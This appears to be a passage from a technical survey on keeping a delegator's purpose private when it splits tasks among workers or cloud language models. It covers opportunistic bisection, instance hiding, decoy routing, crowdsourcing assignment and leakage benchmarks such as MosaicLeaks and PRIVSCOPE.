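*Opportunistic bisection*, which Tsitsiklis and colleagues designed for this version, takes advantage of that. The firm first makes ten "guesses" spread evenly over the range, each a pair of test prices €1,000 apart. If the answer lies between the two prices of a guess, the firm has found it, and hides this by running a fake bisection somewhere else, using coin flips in place of the replies. If all ten guesses miss, it runs a real bisection in the part that contains the answer. The rival can't tell a fake bisection from a real one, so all ten guesses remain possible. This takes 37 queries. Xu and colleagues reduce the number to 35 by placing some of the guesses where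 they also narrow the search.

The ten guesses together cover only about one part in 100,000 of the range. If all prices are equally likely, a rival who always bets on the last test price is right more than 99.99% of the time. Tsitsiklis and colleagues point out this weakness themselves and recommend replicated bisection for the Bayesian version.

In terms of probability, the deterministic guarantee means that, for any sequence of queries, every method of guessing has at most a 1/L chance of success for at least one value that is still possible. A rival who bets on the last test price does not violate this guarantee, because the bet loses whenever one of the guesses was right. But a real rival would accept a method that almost always works, so a decomposer should plan for about 152 queries rather than 35.

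### When the worker also writes the answers

Unlike the observer in this model, a worker writes the replies. If the firm hired the rival to run the surveys, the rival would know after each one whether the answer was higher or lower. The nine copied searches would be useless because the rival could see from the first ten replies which part of the range contained the answer.

Private sequential learning therefore protects against someone who reads the questions in transit, but not against the worker who answers them. If the answers alone determine the secret, the worker can infer it as easily as the decomposer can. The decomposer can hide its conclusion only if that conclusion also depends on something the worker doesn't know.

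Tsitsiklis and colleagues' example with private weights has this property. The learner wants to maximise

f(x) = w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + … + w_m·f_m(x)

where each f_i is a concave function, meaning that its slope falls as x increases. The worker knows the functions but not the weights. For each test value x, the worker reports the slope of every function. The learner multiplies the slopes by the weights and adds them up. A positive sum means that the best x is higher, and a negative sum means that it is lower.

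For example, the takeover firm may be deciding what share of the target's production to move to Poland. For any given share, the researcher can estimate how a small increase would affect costs, delivery times and relations with the unions, but only the firm knows how much it cares about each. After answering, the researcher still doesn't know whether the firm will consider a higher or lower share next, so the firm can again hide its real search among copies.

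The copies have to be plausible, though. If costs, delivery times and union relations would all improve with a higher share, then a higher share is better under any set of positive weights, and the researcher can tell which way the firm will go. The best share must lie between the lowest and highest of the shares that are best for each consideration alone, so copied searches outside that range are wasted. A researcher who has some idea of the firm's priorities can also rule out some of the copies inside the range, or at least judge them less likely.

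*Private sequential search and optimization* (Xu, 2017), a master's thesis, analyses this model with the data provider as the adversary. It gives strategies whose worst-case number of queries is within an additive constant of the minimum. As with the 35 queries above, a firm should check whether such a worst-case guarantee also protects against a researcher who bets on the most likely answer.

### Richer answers, noise and several numbers

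Most subtasks return more than a yes or no. *Learner-Private Convex Optimization* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2021) covers the case where each reply gives the exact slope of the unknown function at the test value, again hidden from the observer. This extra detail barely changes the number of queries that privacy requires. In the worst-case version, when L is at least log₂(1/δ), the learner needs between 2L + log₂(δ/α) − 2 and 2L + log₂(δ/α) queries, which is 33 to 35 for the surveys above. In the Bayesian version, the number of queries again grows in proportion to L.

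Both results hold only if the family of possible functions is varied enough. For the worst-case version, the paper assumes that slopes measured far from the minimum can't be used to determine its exact location. If the function were known to be a parabola, the learner could find the minimum from the slopes at any two points.

Noisy replies make every search longer, including the copies. In their 2020 paper, the same three researchers let each reply be wrong with a fixed probability. If the learner accepts a 1/M chance of missing the answer, it needs at least on the order of log M queries near the answer to overcome the noise. It must repeat these in all L places, which adds a term proportional to L·log M to the total number of queries.

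Hiding several numbers at once can take fewer searches than hiding each one separately. If an observer has to find d numbers together, the learner can use about L^(1/d) copies of each search. For instance, ten copies of each search keep the chance of finding both of two numbers at 1%, because the observer has a 10% chance of finding each one. This assumes the two numbers are unrelated. A company's revenue and its number of employees are related, so an observer could match up the searches, as in the earlier example with separate lists of regions, industries and export markets.

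Tang, Ho and Liu (2021), in *Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study noisy slopes and function values. They find that capping the observer's chance of guessing the answer at 10% multiplies the number of queries by about ten, up to logarithmic factors. They require the cap to hold for every function, which is impossible without some restriction on the observer, because someone who always names the same point is certain to be right whenever that point is the answer. A later version therefore assumes a "reasonable" observer, who starts with no preference among the possible answers and whose beliefs after seeing the queries average out to the starting ones. They credit Xu, Xu and Yang with noticing that the original version left this assumption unstated.

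The results also depend on how the observer guesses. In *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (2023), a learner alternates between a real search and a decoy search, and schedules its real queries for moments when the replies are likely to be less noisy. The paper assumes that the observer can separate the two searches and judges how likely each is to be the real one in proportion to its number of queries. The learner can then hide the real search by making more decoy queries. But an observer who knew the method would pick the search with fewer queries. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (2024) uses the same two-search set-up, but the observer also sees how much the learner pays for each reply.

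### Hiding a destination among the stops on a route

Routing problems are closer to the takeover job, because the traveller knows the goal from the start and the adversary sees the whole route. In *Anonymous Stochastic Routing*, Erturk and Xu (2020) consider a courier who must deliver a package somewhere in a network. Afterwards, an adversary tries to guess which of the places visited was the destination. They measure efficiency by the *delay*, the average number of steps before the courier reaches the destination.

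In a large network where every place connects to every other, the lowest achievable chance that an adversary correctly guesses the courier's destination is about 1/(2w − 1) for an average delay of w steps. If nothing goes wrong on the way, the courier visits n places in random order, one of which is the destination. The adversary then has a 1/n chance of guessing right, and the courier reaches the destination after (n + 1)/2 steps on average. Setting that average equal to w gives n = 2w − 1.

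The same reasoning applies if the takeover firm sends its look-ups one company at a time. With the target and four decoys in random order, the firm has the facts it needs after three companies on average, and the researcher has a 20% chance of guessing the target. The firm therefore waits only about half as long as the total work suggests. But it still has to send the remaining look-ups, because stopping early would reveal which company was the target.

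Erturk and Xu's main contribution concerns journeys in which each step has a fixed probability of taking the courier to a random neighbouring place instead of the intended one. A courier who insists on visiting every stop on a planned list wastes many steps. If half the steps go astray, each planned stop takes about two steps, and an average delay of ten steps gives the adversary about an 11% chance of success, compared with 5.3% when no steps go astray.

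Their strategies use the accidental stops as decoys. The courier chooses each move based on where it has already been, so that the adversary can't tell accidental stops from deliberate ones. In a large, fully connected network, an average delay of ten steps again gives a chance of about 5.3%, even though half the moves go astray.

This works because the adversary sees where the courier went but not where it meant to go. A worker reads the firm's instruction, so an error made after the firm sends it does not hide the target. If the researcher looks up the wrong company, the researcher's notes still show which company the firm asked about. An accident can help the firm only if it changes what the firm sends and is equally likely for every target.

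## Dividing subtasks among workers who do not share what they see

If the takeover firm splits the subtasks among several researchers who never compare notes, the privacy loss to each researcher comes only from the subtasks that researcher receives. In the earlier job of 1,000 look-ups at ε = 0.1 each, 20 researchers would get 50 look-ups apiece. Basic composition then gives a total ε of 5 for each researcher, compared with 100 for a single researcher who sees every look-up.

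| Researchers | Look-ups each | Basic total for each | Guess limit for each | Actual average guess probability | The same after a rumour leaves two companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | about 20% | about 87% |
| 3 | 333 | 33 | nearly 100% | about 7% | about 74% |
| 20 | 50 | 5 | 60% | about 2.3% | about 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.7% | about 1.4% | about 54% |

The last two columns assume the earlier scheme in which the firm chooses between two look-ups at each step.

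If researchers pool what they have seen, their losses add up again. Any five of the 20 have 250 look-ups between them, for a total loss of 25, and all 20 together know as much as a single researcher doing the whole job would. Splitting the work also means more people can guess the target. At least one of the 20 would name the right company in about 37% of jobs, compared with 18% if all 20 guessed at random.

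### Random assignment doesn't reduce ε further

Differentially private software often analyses a random sample of a database and reports a smaller ε as a result. According to Steinke, if each record enters the sample with probability at most p, the guarantee improves from ε to ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), which is about pε when ε is small. Sampling helps because it may leave out a person's record, and an observer can't tell whether it did.

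This rule does not apply to a firm that deals out its look-ups at random, so the firm cannot use it with p = 1/20 to lower each researcher's total from 5 to 2.1. The target influences every look-up, so no sample leaves it out, and each researcher knows exactly which look-ups arrived. Steinke's theorem also requires a kind of independence between records, which excludes samples that take either every record or none.

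Assigning look-ups at random makes the guarantee slightly worse, because some researchers get more than others. The busiest of the 20 would typically get about 63 look-ups, for a total of 6.3. The firm should give each researcher exactly 50 and assign them without looking at the target.

### One company for each researcher

Chance does help the firm if a researcher may receive no look-ups on the target. In the short job, each company requires ten look-ups. The firm picks 19 other companies at random, shuffles them with the target, and gives each of 20 researchers all ten look-ups for one company. One researcher therefore works on the target, while the other 19 work on decoys.

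No published theorem appears to cover this scheme, but ε is easy to calculate. A given researcher receives a given company with probability 1/20 if it is the target, and with probability (19/99) × (1/20) if it is not. The ratio is 99/19, or 5.2, so ε = 1.65 for each researcher. Each researcher's company has a 5% chance of being the target.

The firm always gets its answers, and the whole job takes 200 look-ups. With a single worker, guaranteeing the answers at any finite ε required all 1,000. The 20 streams together still have an infinite ε because they leave out 80 companies, so this reduction in look-ups depends on nobody seeing all 20 streams.

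Partial collusion does limited damage here. If c of the researchers pool their streams, their joint guarantee is

ε = ln((100 − c) / (20 − c))

This is 2.2 for ten researchers and 4.4 for 19. Their best guess is still right only 5% of the time, since every company they have seen is equally likely to be the real one. As with other decoys, each researcher must keep the same company in any later batch.

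### Instance hiding with one worker

*Instance hiding*, a method from cryptography, gives stronger protection for some kinds of question. The query each worker receives has the same distribution whatever the secret is, so ε = 0, and the asker still gets the exact answer.

Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian set out the problem in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*. A wants to know f(x) but can't compute it. B can compute f and will do so for any input A sends. A has to disguise x as another input y, get f(y) from B, and work out f(x) from it, without letting B infer x from y.

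For some functions this is easy. Suppose the firm wants to know which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. It picks a random exponent, say 7, and finds that 2⁷ leaves 7. It multiplies 9 by 7 to get 63, which leaves 8, and asks the worker which power of 2 leaves 8. The worker answers 3. The firm subtracts its 7 to get −4, and because the remainders repeat every ten powers, the answer is 6. The worker was equally likely to receive any number from 1 to 10, whatever the firm wanted to know. *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, by Mu and Vasudevan, uses an abstract version of this problem, the discrete logarithm, as an example. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the exponent becomes very hard for the worker, but the firm's steps stay easy.

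Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian's main theorem is that an asker with a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time cannot have one worker compute an NP-hard function of x while hiding everything about x except its length. NP-hard functions are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and they include many scheduling and allocation problems. The theorem assumes, as most complexity theorists believe, that there is no collapse at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems.

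The original theorem required perfect hiding. Mu and Vasudevan extended it to protocols with a very small leak, in which the worker also has to prove that the answer is right. Neither result rules out a scheme with a moderate guarantee such as ε = 1. They also don't affect a firm with a short list of candidates, because it can ask about every entry. Asking about every possibility becomes impossible when the secret is long, because the number of possible inputs doubles with each extra bit.

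### Three workers and a quadratic

With several workers who can't communicate, the negative result no longer applies. Suppose the firm wants the value of f(x) = x² + 3x at a secret number x between 0 and 10. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. If the secret is 4, the firm proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 7.
2. It calculates 4 + 7t for t = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 11, 18 and 25, or 0, 7 and 3 modulo 11. It sends one of these to each of three workers.
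3. The workers reply with f(0) = 0, f(7) = 70 ≡ 4 and f(3) = 18 ≡ 7.
4. The firm combines the replies as 3·0 − 3·4 + 7 = −5 ≡ 6.

Calculating f(4) directly gives the same result, 28 ≡ 6. The method works because f(4 + 7t) is a quadratic in t, and three values determine a quadratic. Its value at t = 0 is always three times the first, minus three times the second, plus the third.

The second worker sees only the number 7, which is x + 2r modulo 11 for some random r. If x were 0, r would have to be 9, and if x were 1, r would have to be 3. Each of the 11 possible secrets matches exactly one r, and all values of r were equally likely, so the worker learns nothing about x from the 7, however much computing power it has.

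Two workers together can recover the secret. The first saw x + r and the second saw x + 2r, so twice the first number minus the second is x. Here that is 2·0 − 7 = −7 ≡ 4.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, call a function *random-self-reducible* if its value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs in this way. Every polynomial of modest degree is random-self-reducible if the arithmetic is done modulo a large enough prime. But Feigenbaum and Fortnow show that NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, are not random-self-reducible if the asker prepares all its queries in advance, again unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

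### Extending the method to every function

Functions that lack this property can still be hidden if the workers evaluate a related polynomial instead. Suppose each researcher already has a table of the pension deficits of all 100 companies, and the firm wants the target's figure. The firm can write the target's place in the list as seven binary digits. From the table, each researcher can build a polynomial in seven variables that equals a company's deficit when given that company's digits. They multiply each deficit by seven factors, one for each digit, whose product is 1 for that company and 0 for every other, and then add up the results. The polynomial has degree 7, and a polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 workers, so the firm needs eight.

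In general, this method needs about m + 1 workers to compute a function of m bits. In *Security with Low Communication Overhead*, Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues reduced the number to about m/log m for every function. They split the bits into blocks of about log m and replaced each product of bits within a block with a new variable, which lowers the degree of the polynomial but lengthens the messages.

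The same trade-off is available for the takeover list. The last column assumes that each pair of researchers has a 1% chance of comparing notes, independently of the others:

| How the firm encodes the target | Degree | Researchers | Numbers sent to each | Chance that some pair compares notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven binary digits | 7 | 8 | 7 | 25% |
| Row and column in a 10 × 10 grid | 2 | 3 | 20 | 3% |
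| One slot for each company | 1 | 2 | 100 | 1% |

For a list this short, sending 100 numbers takes almost no effort, so the firm should choose the version with two researchers. If the secret were 100 bits long, that version would require more numbers than anyone could send.

To protect against groups of c colluding workers, Beaver and colleagues replace the straight line through the secret, 4 + 7t in the example, with a random curve of degree c. This takes 1 + c·d workers, or about 1 + c·m/log m for an arbitrary function. The quadratic needs five workers to protect against any two colluding. Any three could recover the secret, so the protection ends abruptly at the threshold, whereas differential privacy weakens gradually as ε grows.

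With one slot for each company, d is 1. The firm can then hire c + 1 researchers, who can identify the target only if all of them pool what they see. SharedRequest, the earlier scheme in which an intermediary adds decoys for many users, has a similar extension that uses several intermediaries. Mai and colleagues explain that an adversary would need help from all of them and from the model provider. Adding parties makes such schemes safer because an attacker needs every party, whereas it would weaken a scheme that any two parties could break.

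The number of workers needed also depends on what "not colluding" means. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) reports that if workers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk during the job, about as many workers as the input has bits are enough for any yes-or-no function. If they can't collude at any time, two are enough. Fortnow and Szegedy's *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions* shows that two workers who each return a single bit can't handle NP-hard problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The paper leaves open what two workers can do with longer answers.

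### What the workers must be able to do

These theorems assume workers with unlimited computing power who give exact answers. In the pension example, the numbers a researcher receives don't correspond to any company, so the researcher can't look up an answer and has to put all 100 deficits into the formula. If the researchers don't already have those figures, each must research all 100 companies. The firm could get the same ε = 0 more cheaply by asking one researcher for all 100 figures and ignoring 99 of them. Instance hiding helps when the workers already hold the data, or can compute it quickly, and the firm wants to avoid receiving or paying for all of it.

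The researchers also have to use identical data. In a simple version with two researchers, the firm asks one for the total deficit of a random set of companies. It asks the other for the total of the same set with the target added, or removed if it was already there. The difference between the totals gives the target's deficit. But if both researchers estimate the deficits themselves, with independent errors of about €1 million per company, the difference will be off by about €10 million, because the two totals together contain about 100 estimates.

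Wrong answers can also go unnoticed. If the second worker in the quadratic example replied 5 instead of 4, the firm would calculate 3 instead of 6. Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup (1991), in *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, point out that ordinary instance hiding keeps the input from the workers but relies on their answers being correct. They add proofs of correctness for a large class of functions, using two workers for each query. The firm could detect a single error more simply by sending a fourth worker the next point, 4 + 7·4 ≡ 10. The correct reply is 9, and if one of the first three replies is wrong, they will predict a different value. A mismatch would show that someone made a mistake but not who.

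A lying worker can sometimes break the secrecy too. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues note in *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions* that a false answer may break the guarantee when later queries depend on earlier answers. The firm can avoid this by fixing all its queries before it reads any reply.

Most research and writing subtasks lack the algebraic structure that these methods require. A firm can add two pension deficits, but it can't add a summary of Belgian packaging rules to a summary of Polish ones and then subtract the part it doesn't need. A researcher also can't look up a random point between "groundwater permits in Flanders" and "rents for refrigerated warehouses".

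*Ask Without Telling* (2026) describes a similar method for tasks in ordinary language. In one example, a health authority needs help dividing scarce supplies among hospitals. A small model on the user's side rewrites the task as a substitute with a different apparent purpose, a cloud model returns a plan for the substitute, and the small model applies the plan to the real task. These steps resemble those Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian described. But ε = 0 requires the substitute to have the same distribution for every possible original, and rewriting by a language model doesn't ensure this.

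### Assigning sensitive tasks to a crowd

*Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks* (Celis, Reddy and colleagues, 2016) considers jobs such as typing up forms, transcribing live audio or tagging images. A completed form may be private even though no single box on it is, so an employer can give different boxes to different people.

Celis and colleagues define *information loss functions*, which measure how much private information an assignment of pieces to workers reveals. They then design assignment methods for three settings:

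| Setting | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PUSH | The employer assigns the pieces | No privacy loss |
| PULL | Workers choose their pieces | Some loss, with tight theoretical guarantees |
| Tug Of War | A compromise between the two | Provably less loss than PULL, and independent of the number of tasks even if workers collude |

In tests on simulated and real collusion networks, the methods did better than the theoretical guarantees.

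In the PUSH setting, an employer with enough workers can reach zero loss by never giving anyone two boxes from the same form, if the loss function assigns no loss to a single box. Zero loss doesn't mean ε = 0, however. Of the ten look-ups from the beginning of the takeover example, even the least revealing rules out 48 of the 100 companies. If ten researchers each did one look-up, none could guess the target with more than a 1/30 chance of being right, but every researcher's ε would still be infinite because each look-up rules out some companies.

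A loss function also helps the firm decide which look-ups to keep together. If it had only two researchers and gave one the first five look-ups, that researcher could narrow the list to five companies. The firm should give overlapping questions, such as those about Belgian pensions and Belgian electricity, to the same researcher and split questions that narrow the list in different ways between the two.

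The firm then has to find workers who won't collude. The method in *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) estimates the probability of collusion for each pair of workers from their answers and an estimate of the true answers, then uses these probabilities to select workers before assigning the tasks. This could catch people who copy each other's mistakes, but probably not two careful researchers who answer independently and then discuss what the questions have in common. It could also wrongly flag two copies of a language model, which tend to make the same mistakes without any contact.

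Hiring more workers to correct mistakes exposes the data to more people. *Assuring privacy and reliability in crowdsourcing with coding* (2014) hides the data by changing it randomly and uses error-correcting codes to recover the right result from many imperfect answers. It models how the quality of the work relates to privacy against colluding workers and to the cost of a larger crowd.

### Separate sessions of one model

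Separate sessions with a language model count as separate workers if the concern is what the model itself might guess and the sessions share no text. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they resemble workers who agreed on a strategy beforehand. The ε bounds and the polynomial schemes already allow for such agreement, but not for a shared folder or memory feature that links the sessions. Combining all the answers in one session would reveal the whole job to the model, so the firm should do that step itself or use a model on its own computers.

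Dividing the look-ups adds no protection against a provider that logs every session, and instance hiding fails completely. An employee who knew the method and found 0, 7 and 3 in the same log could calculate the secret, 4.

Opening several accounts helps only if the provider can't link them through payment details, network addresses, timing or the subject of the questions. Using several providers is safer, but two of them may run on the same company's machines, and a service that forwards prompts to many models receives every prompt. If a firm finds three independent providers, the chance that any given one could guess the target is about 7%, or 74% after the rumour (first table, second row).

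In *Beyond Local vs. External*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose sending the pieces of a sensitive question to several cloud models, partly because providers may log and profile what they receive. They trained a model to write pieces that reveal little, against an attacker that tries to reconstruct the question. On one set of biomedical questions, the attacker's first guess was right 18.4% of the time, compared with 19.3% to 21.5% for four other methods. But the attacker reads all the pieces together, which is the right test for providers that pool their logs but doesn't measure how much dividing the pieces among models would protect the user.

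Because providers keep logs, the workers' records must also stay separate after the job ends. The theoretical model assumes that workers can't communicate while the job is running, but two providers could combine their records years later after a merger, a court order or a pair of data breaches. A firm planning a takeover may need secrecy for only a few months, while a research laboratory could need it for a decade. Neither can verify that providers will never share records, so both should calculate one ε for each provider and another for all providers combined. If exposure would be ruinous, the combined ε has to stay within the limit.

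## Testing a scheme with an adversary that guesses the purpose

A firm whose look-ups come from a language model rarely knows the probabilities it would need to calculate ε, but it can still test its scheme. It runs the scheme many times with known targets, shows the streams to an adversary, and counts how often the adversary names the right company.

This test can show that a scheme leaks at least a certain amount. If the adversary guesses correctly more often than some ε allows, the scheme doesn't satisfy that ε. The test can't set an upper limit on the leakage, because a better adversary might succeed where this one fails.

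### From a success rate to ε

The conversion turns the earlier limit on guessing around. With K equally likely goals, no adversary can be right more often than e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1). If an adversary achieves a success rate of a, solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln(a(K − 1) / (1 − a))

If an adversary picks the right goal out of ten 30% of the time, ε is at least ln(0.3 × 9/0.7), or about 1.35. If the scheme also has a δ, the accuracy a in the numerator becomes a − δ.

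The firm only has an estimate of a, so it should put a lower confidence limit into the formula instead. These are the one-sided 95% limits for the same 30% rate among ten goals:

| Right guesses | Lower limit on the success rate | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 14% | 0.38 |
| 30 of 100 | 22.5% | 0.96 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27.6% | 1.23 |

The number of trials also limits what a test can show. Even if the adversary guesses right in 100 out of 100 trials, that proves only that ε is at least 5.7. Rare leaks are easy to miss. If a scheme names the target in one job in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

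An average success rate can hide a serious leak. Under the earlier scheme that names the target in one job in eight, an adversary choosing among 100 companies guesses correctly 13% of the time. That rate implies only that ε is at least 2.7, although no finite ε covers the scheme. The firm can get a higher lower bound by letting the adversary decline to guess. Suppose the adversary names the brewer in 12% of the jobs about the brewer and in 0.1% of the jobs about the dairy. The ratio is 120, so ε is at least ln 120, or 4.8, before allowing for sampling error.

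A short test can catch a broken proof. The hops-and-milk scheme appeared to have ε = ln 3, or 1.1, but its last question always revealed the company. An adversary that checked that question would be right in 20 jobs out of 20. That result would put a lower limit of 86% on its success rate, so with two companies ε must be at least 1.8.

### MosaicLeaks

Most published tests let the adversary guess freely instead of choosing from a list, so their results don't convert to ε. Gurung and colleagues built MosaicLeaks from 1,001 research tasks, each a chain of two to seven questions. Most chains mix questions about a fictional company's private documents with questions about the public web. Later questions depend on earlier answers, which can lead an AI agent to include figures from the private documents in its web searches.

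The adversary, a language model called StepFun-3.5-Flash, sees only the web searches, in order. The tests measure three kinds of leakage:

- For *intent leakage*, the adversary lists the questions it thinks the agent was researching.
- For *answer leakage*, it receives questions about the private documents and tries to answer them.
- For *full-information leakage*, it has to state true private facts about the company without any questions to guide it.

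The model judges the results in a separate call. The main measure, *privacy leakage*, is the share of tasks in which the adversary got at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. It excludes intent leakage, which is the closest measure of whether the adversary can guess a parent goal.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, as the agent:

| Version of the agent | Chains fully solved | Web searches per chain | Privacy leakage | Intent leakage |
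|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 3.8 | 34.0% | 51.1% |
| With a prompt about privacy | 44.5% | 3.2 | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| Trained for task success | 59.3% | 7.4 | 51.8% | 63.5% |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 5.1 | 6.5% | 24.2% |

Prompting worked well for some models and not at all for others. It cut privacy leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma4-31B-IT, but leakage stayed at about 40% for StepFun-3.5-Flash. Prompting mainly made agents search less and changed little about how they worded their searches.

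Training for task success alone made leakage worse, partly because the agent searched almost twice as often, which gave the adversary more evidence. For the privacy training, Gurung and colleagues added a penalty based on a classifier that estimates whether a list of searches leaks private facts. Each time the agent plans a batch of searches, the penalty is either how much the batch leaks alone or how much it adds to what the recent searches already leak, whichever is larger. Privacy leakage was 15.1% when the penalty counted only what a batch leaks alone, and 14.5% with a version that counted only what a batch adds in combination.

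The trained agent still searched more than the original agent, but it worded its searches more carefully. The share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

### The same searches, read by a stronger model

StepFun-3.5-Flash had also supplied the labels for the classifier, so the agent had in effect trained against the model that later tested it. Gurung and colleagues therefore gave the searches from 100 test tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 as well, as both adversary and judge:

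| Version of the agent | Privacy leakage, StepFun | Privacy leakage, Opus | Intent leakage, StepFun | Intent leakage, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained for task success | 49.7% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained for success and privacy | 7.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 75.7% |

When the adversary changed from StepFun to Opus, the trained agent kept most of its protection for private facts but lost most of the protection for its purpose. A firm testing with StepFun would have concluded that the agent hides its purpose four times out of five, but Opus identified the purpose three times out of four.

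Some of the difference may come from Opus scoring more generously than StepFun. On a separate sample of 300 runs, Opus gave intent guesses an average of 4.40 out of 5, while StepFun gave them 3.27. The training never penalised intent leakage directly, so an agent trained to hide its purpose might reveal less.

### Training against an attacker

Yao and colleagues did train directly against an attacker that tries to reconstruct the question. In their method, GTKA, a local model called the generator writes nine general sub-questions for each sensitive question. A cloud model answers them, and a local model combines the answers. The attacker is another local model. Training repeats these steps for five rounds:

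1. The generator writes four sets of sub-questions for each original question.
2. The attacker trains on these sets and the originals they came from.
3. Each set earns a score, which rises with the quality of the final answer and falls as the attacker's reconstruction gets closer to the original. Answer quality has twice the weight.
4. The generator trains to prefer the best set to the worst.

On biomedical questions, GTKA with a local model of 3 billion parameters scored 16.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. The local model alone scored 12.6, and the cloud model scored 19.2 when given the original question. GTKA therefore recovered a little more than half of the benefit of using the cloud model.

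The first-guess rate of 18.4% given earlier comes from a test in which the attacker ranked possible source passages, one of them real. The attacker put the real passage in the top three 36.1% of the time. Without the preference training in step 4, that rate was 38.5%, so training against the attacker lowered it by only about two points. Three human experts put the real passage first 21.7% of the time on the same kind of test, which suggests that the automatic attacker wasn't the strongest available.

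An attack rate of 18.4% is close to chance with six candidates, but with 100 it implies an ε of at least 3.1. Yao and colleagues give no value for N, the number of candidates, but their other scores put a lower limit on it. The average of 1/rank for the real passage was 0.284. First places contribute 0.184 of this, and second and third places at least 0.059. That leaves at most 0.041 for the 64% of cases in which the real passage came fourth or lower, so 1/rank averaged at most 0.064 in those cases. Some of those ranks must have been 16 or worse, so N is at least 16. If all the candidates were equally likely beforehand, ε is then at least 1.2.

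One of the paper's examples shows how much general questions can give away. The original question was how a signalling pathway called Wnt/β-catenin controls genes in cartilage cells. One sub-question was only about how the binding of a molecule to a receptor can stop proteins from breaking down. The cloud model, which was the worker, used Wnt and β-catenin as the example in its reply, so it had already come up with the right pathway.

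### Guessing a prompt from the websites an agent visits

An adversary can learn a lot without seeing the text of the subtasks. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) considers an AI agent that runs on the user's computer and visits 70 to 140 web domains for each prompt. An internet provider can see which domains the agent visits, when it visits them and how much data is transferred, but not the page contents.

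The adversary runs a similar agent on its own prompts to collect examples. It then gives GPT-4o five examples and the user's list of domains, and asks it to infer the user's prompt. A judge scores how well the goal of the inferred prompt matches that of the real one, from 0 to 1. The average score over 20 test prompts was 0.77 with the five examples and 0.665 without any, so knowing how the agent behaves helps the adversary.

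The defence was to run the agent on decoy prompts at the same time:

| What the adversary saw | Same-goal score |
|---|---|
| All domains, no decoys | 0.77 |
| A random 10% of the domains | 0.61 |
| A random 2% of the domains | 0.35 |
| One decoy, visits in their original order | 0.61 |
| Five decoys, visits in their original order | 0.57 |
| One decoy, all visits shuffled | 0.73 |
| Five decoys, all visits shuffled | 0.65 |

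Two per cent of the domains is only one or two websites, so an adversary with almost no information could score close to 0.35. Relative to that baseline, five decoys with the visits in order remove about half of the leakage.

The adversary did better when the visits were shuffled than when it saw them in order. Shuffling can't add information, because anyone who sees the visits in order could shuffle them first, so the best possible adversary does at least as well with the order as without it. Either GPT-4o made poor use of the ordered lists or the difference is due to chance, since there were only 20 prompts. In both cases, the lower scores on the ordered lists aren't evidence of extra protection.

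In the study, the adversary also tried to infer 32 personal traits, such as occupation and religion, from a simulated week of browsing. After three sessions, it inferred 6 to 10 traits with high accuracy for most users. After seven sessions, the number was usually 12 to 14, and 19 for some users. Decoys written for an invented person with conflicting traits lowered the median accuracy for occupational traits by 24%, but had no effect on accuracy for traits such as habits.

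### Delegation from a local model to a cloud model

Several recent systems use a trusted local model to control what a stronger cloud model receives. Their tests use different definitions of a leak, which matters more than the differences in their scores.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) used a local model to rewrite real users' prompts before sending them to a cloud model. The answers were as good as the cloud model's own for 85.5% of prompts, and 7.5% of the private details reached the cloud model. This test counts names and similar details left in the prompt, and doesn't include an adversary that tries to guess anything. The ten takeover look-ups never name the target, so this test might count no leaks in them.

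Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026) used a guessing adversary in *PRIVSCOPE*. Their program withholds details that the cloud model doesn't need and makes others less specific, for example by replacing a street address with a city. On 100 medical-booking tasks, the adversary's accuracy at recovering the original details fell from 64.3% to 23.1%. But 88% of the tasks still revealed at least one sensitive fact exactly, compared with 96% without protection. The adversary saw one message at a time, so the test would miss anything revealed only by combining messages. Seeam and colleagues also don't count what the task itself implies, such as the user's need for a dentist, which is the kind of information a decomposer is meant to hide.

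The 100 tasks came from 50 scenarios, each worded in two ways. Tasks that share a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the sampling error is closer to that of a test with 50 tasks.

*Ask Without Telling* tests whether the cloud model can guess a task's purpose from the whole exchange. The model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, had to name the setting of each task, such as hospital supplies, and the operation, such as dividing a scarce stock. When the local model had removed only names and numbers, the cloud model's first guess was right 93% to 99% of the time. With 20 decoys, the rate was 3% to 8% for the setting and 18% to 30% for the operation. When the local model turned the task into a different mathematical problem with a different story, such as finding the cheapest routes through a communication network, the rate was 0% for both.

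Every version solved all 100 tasks. The rewriting used 2.3 to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with about half a million for asking directly and about 12 million for using 20 decoys.

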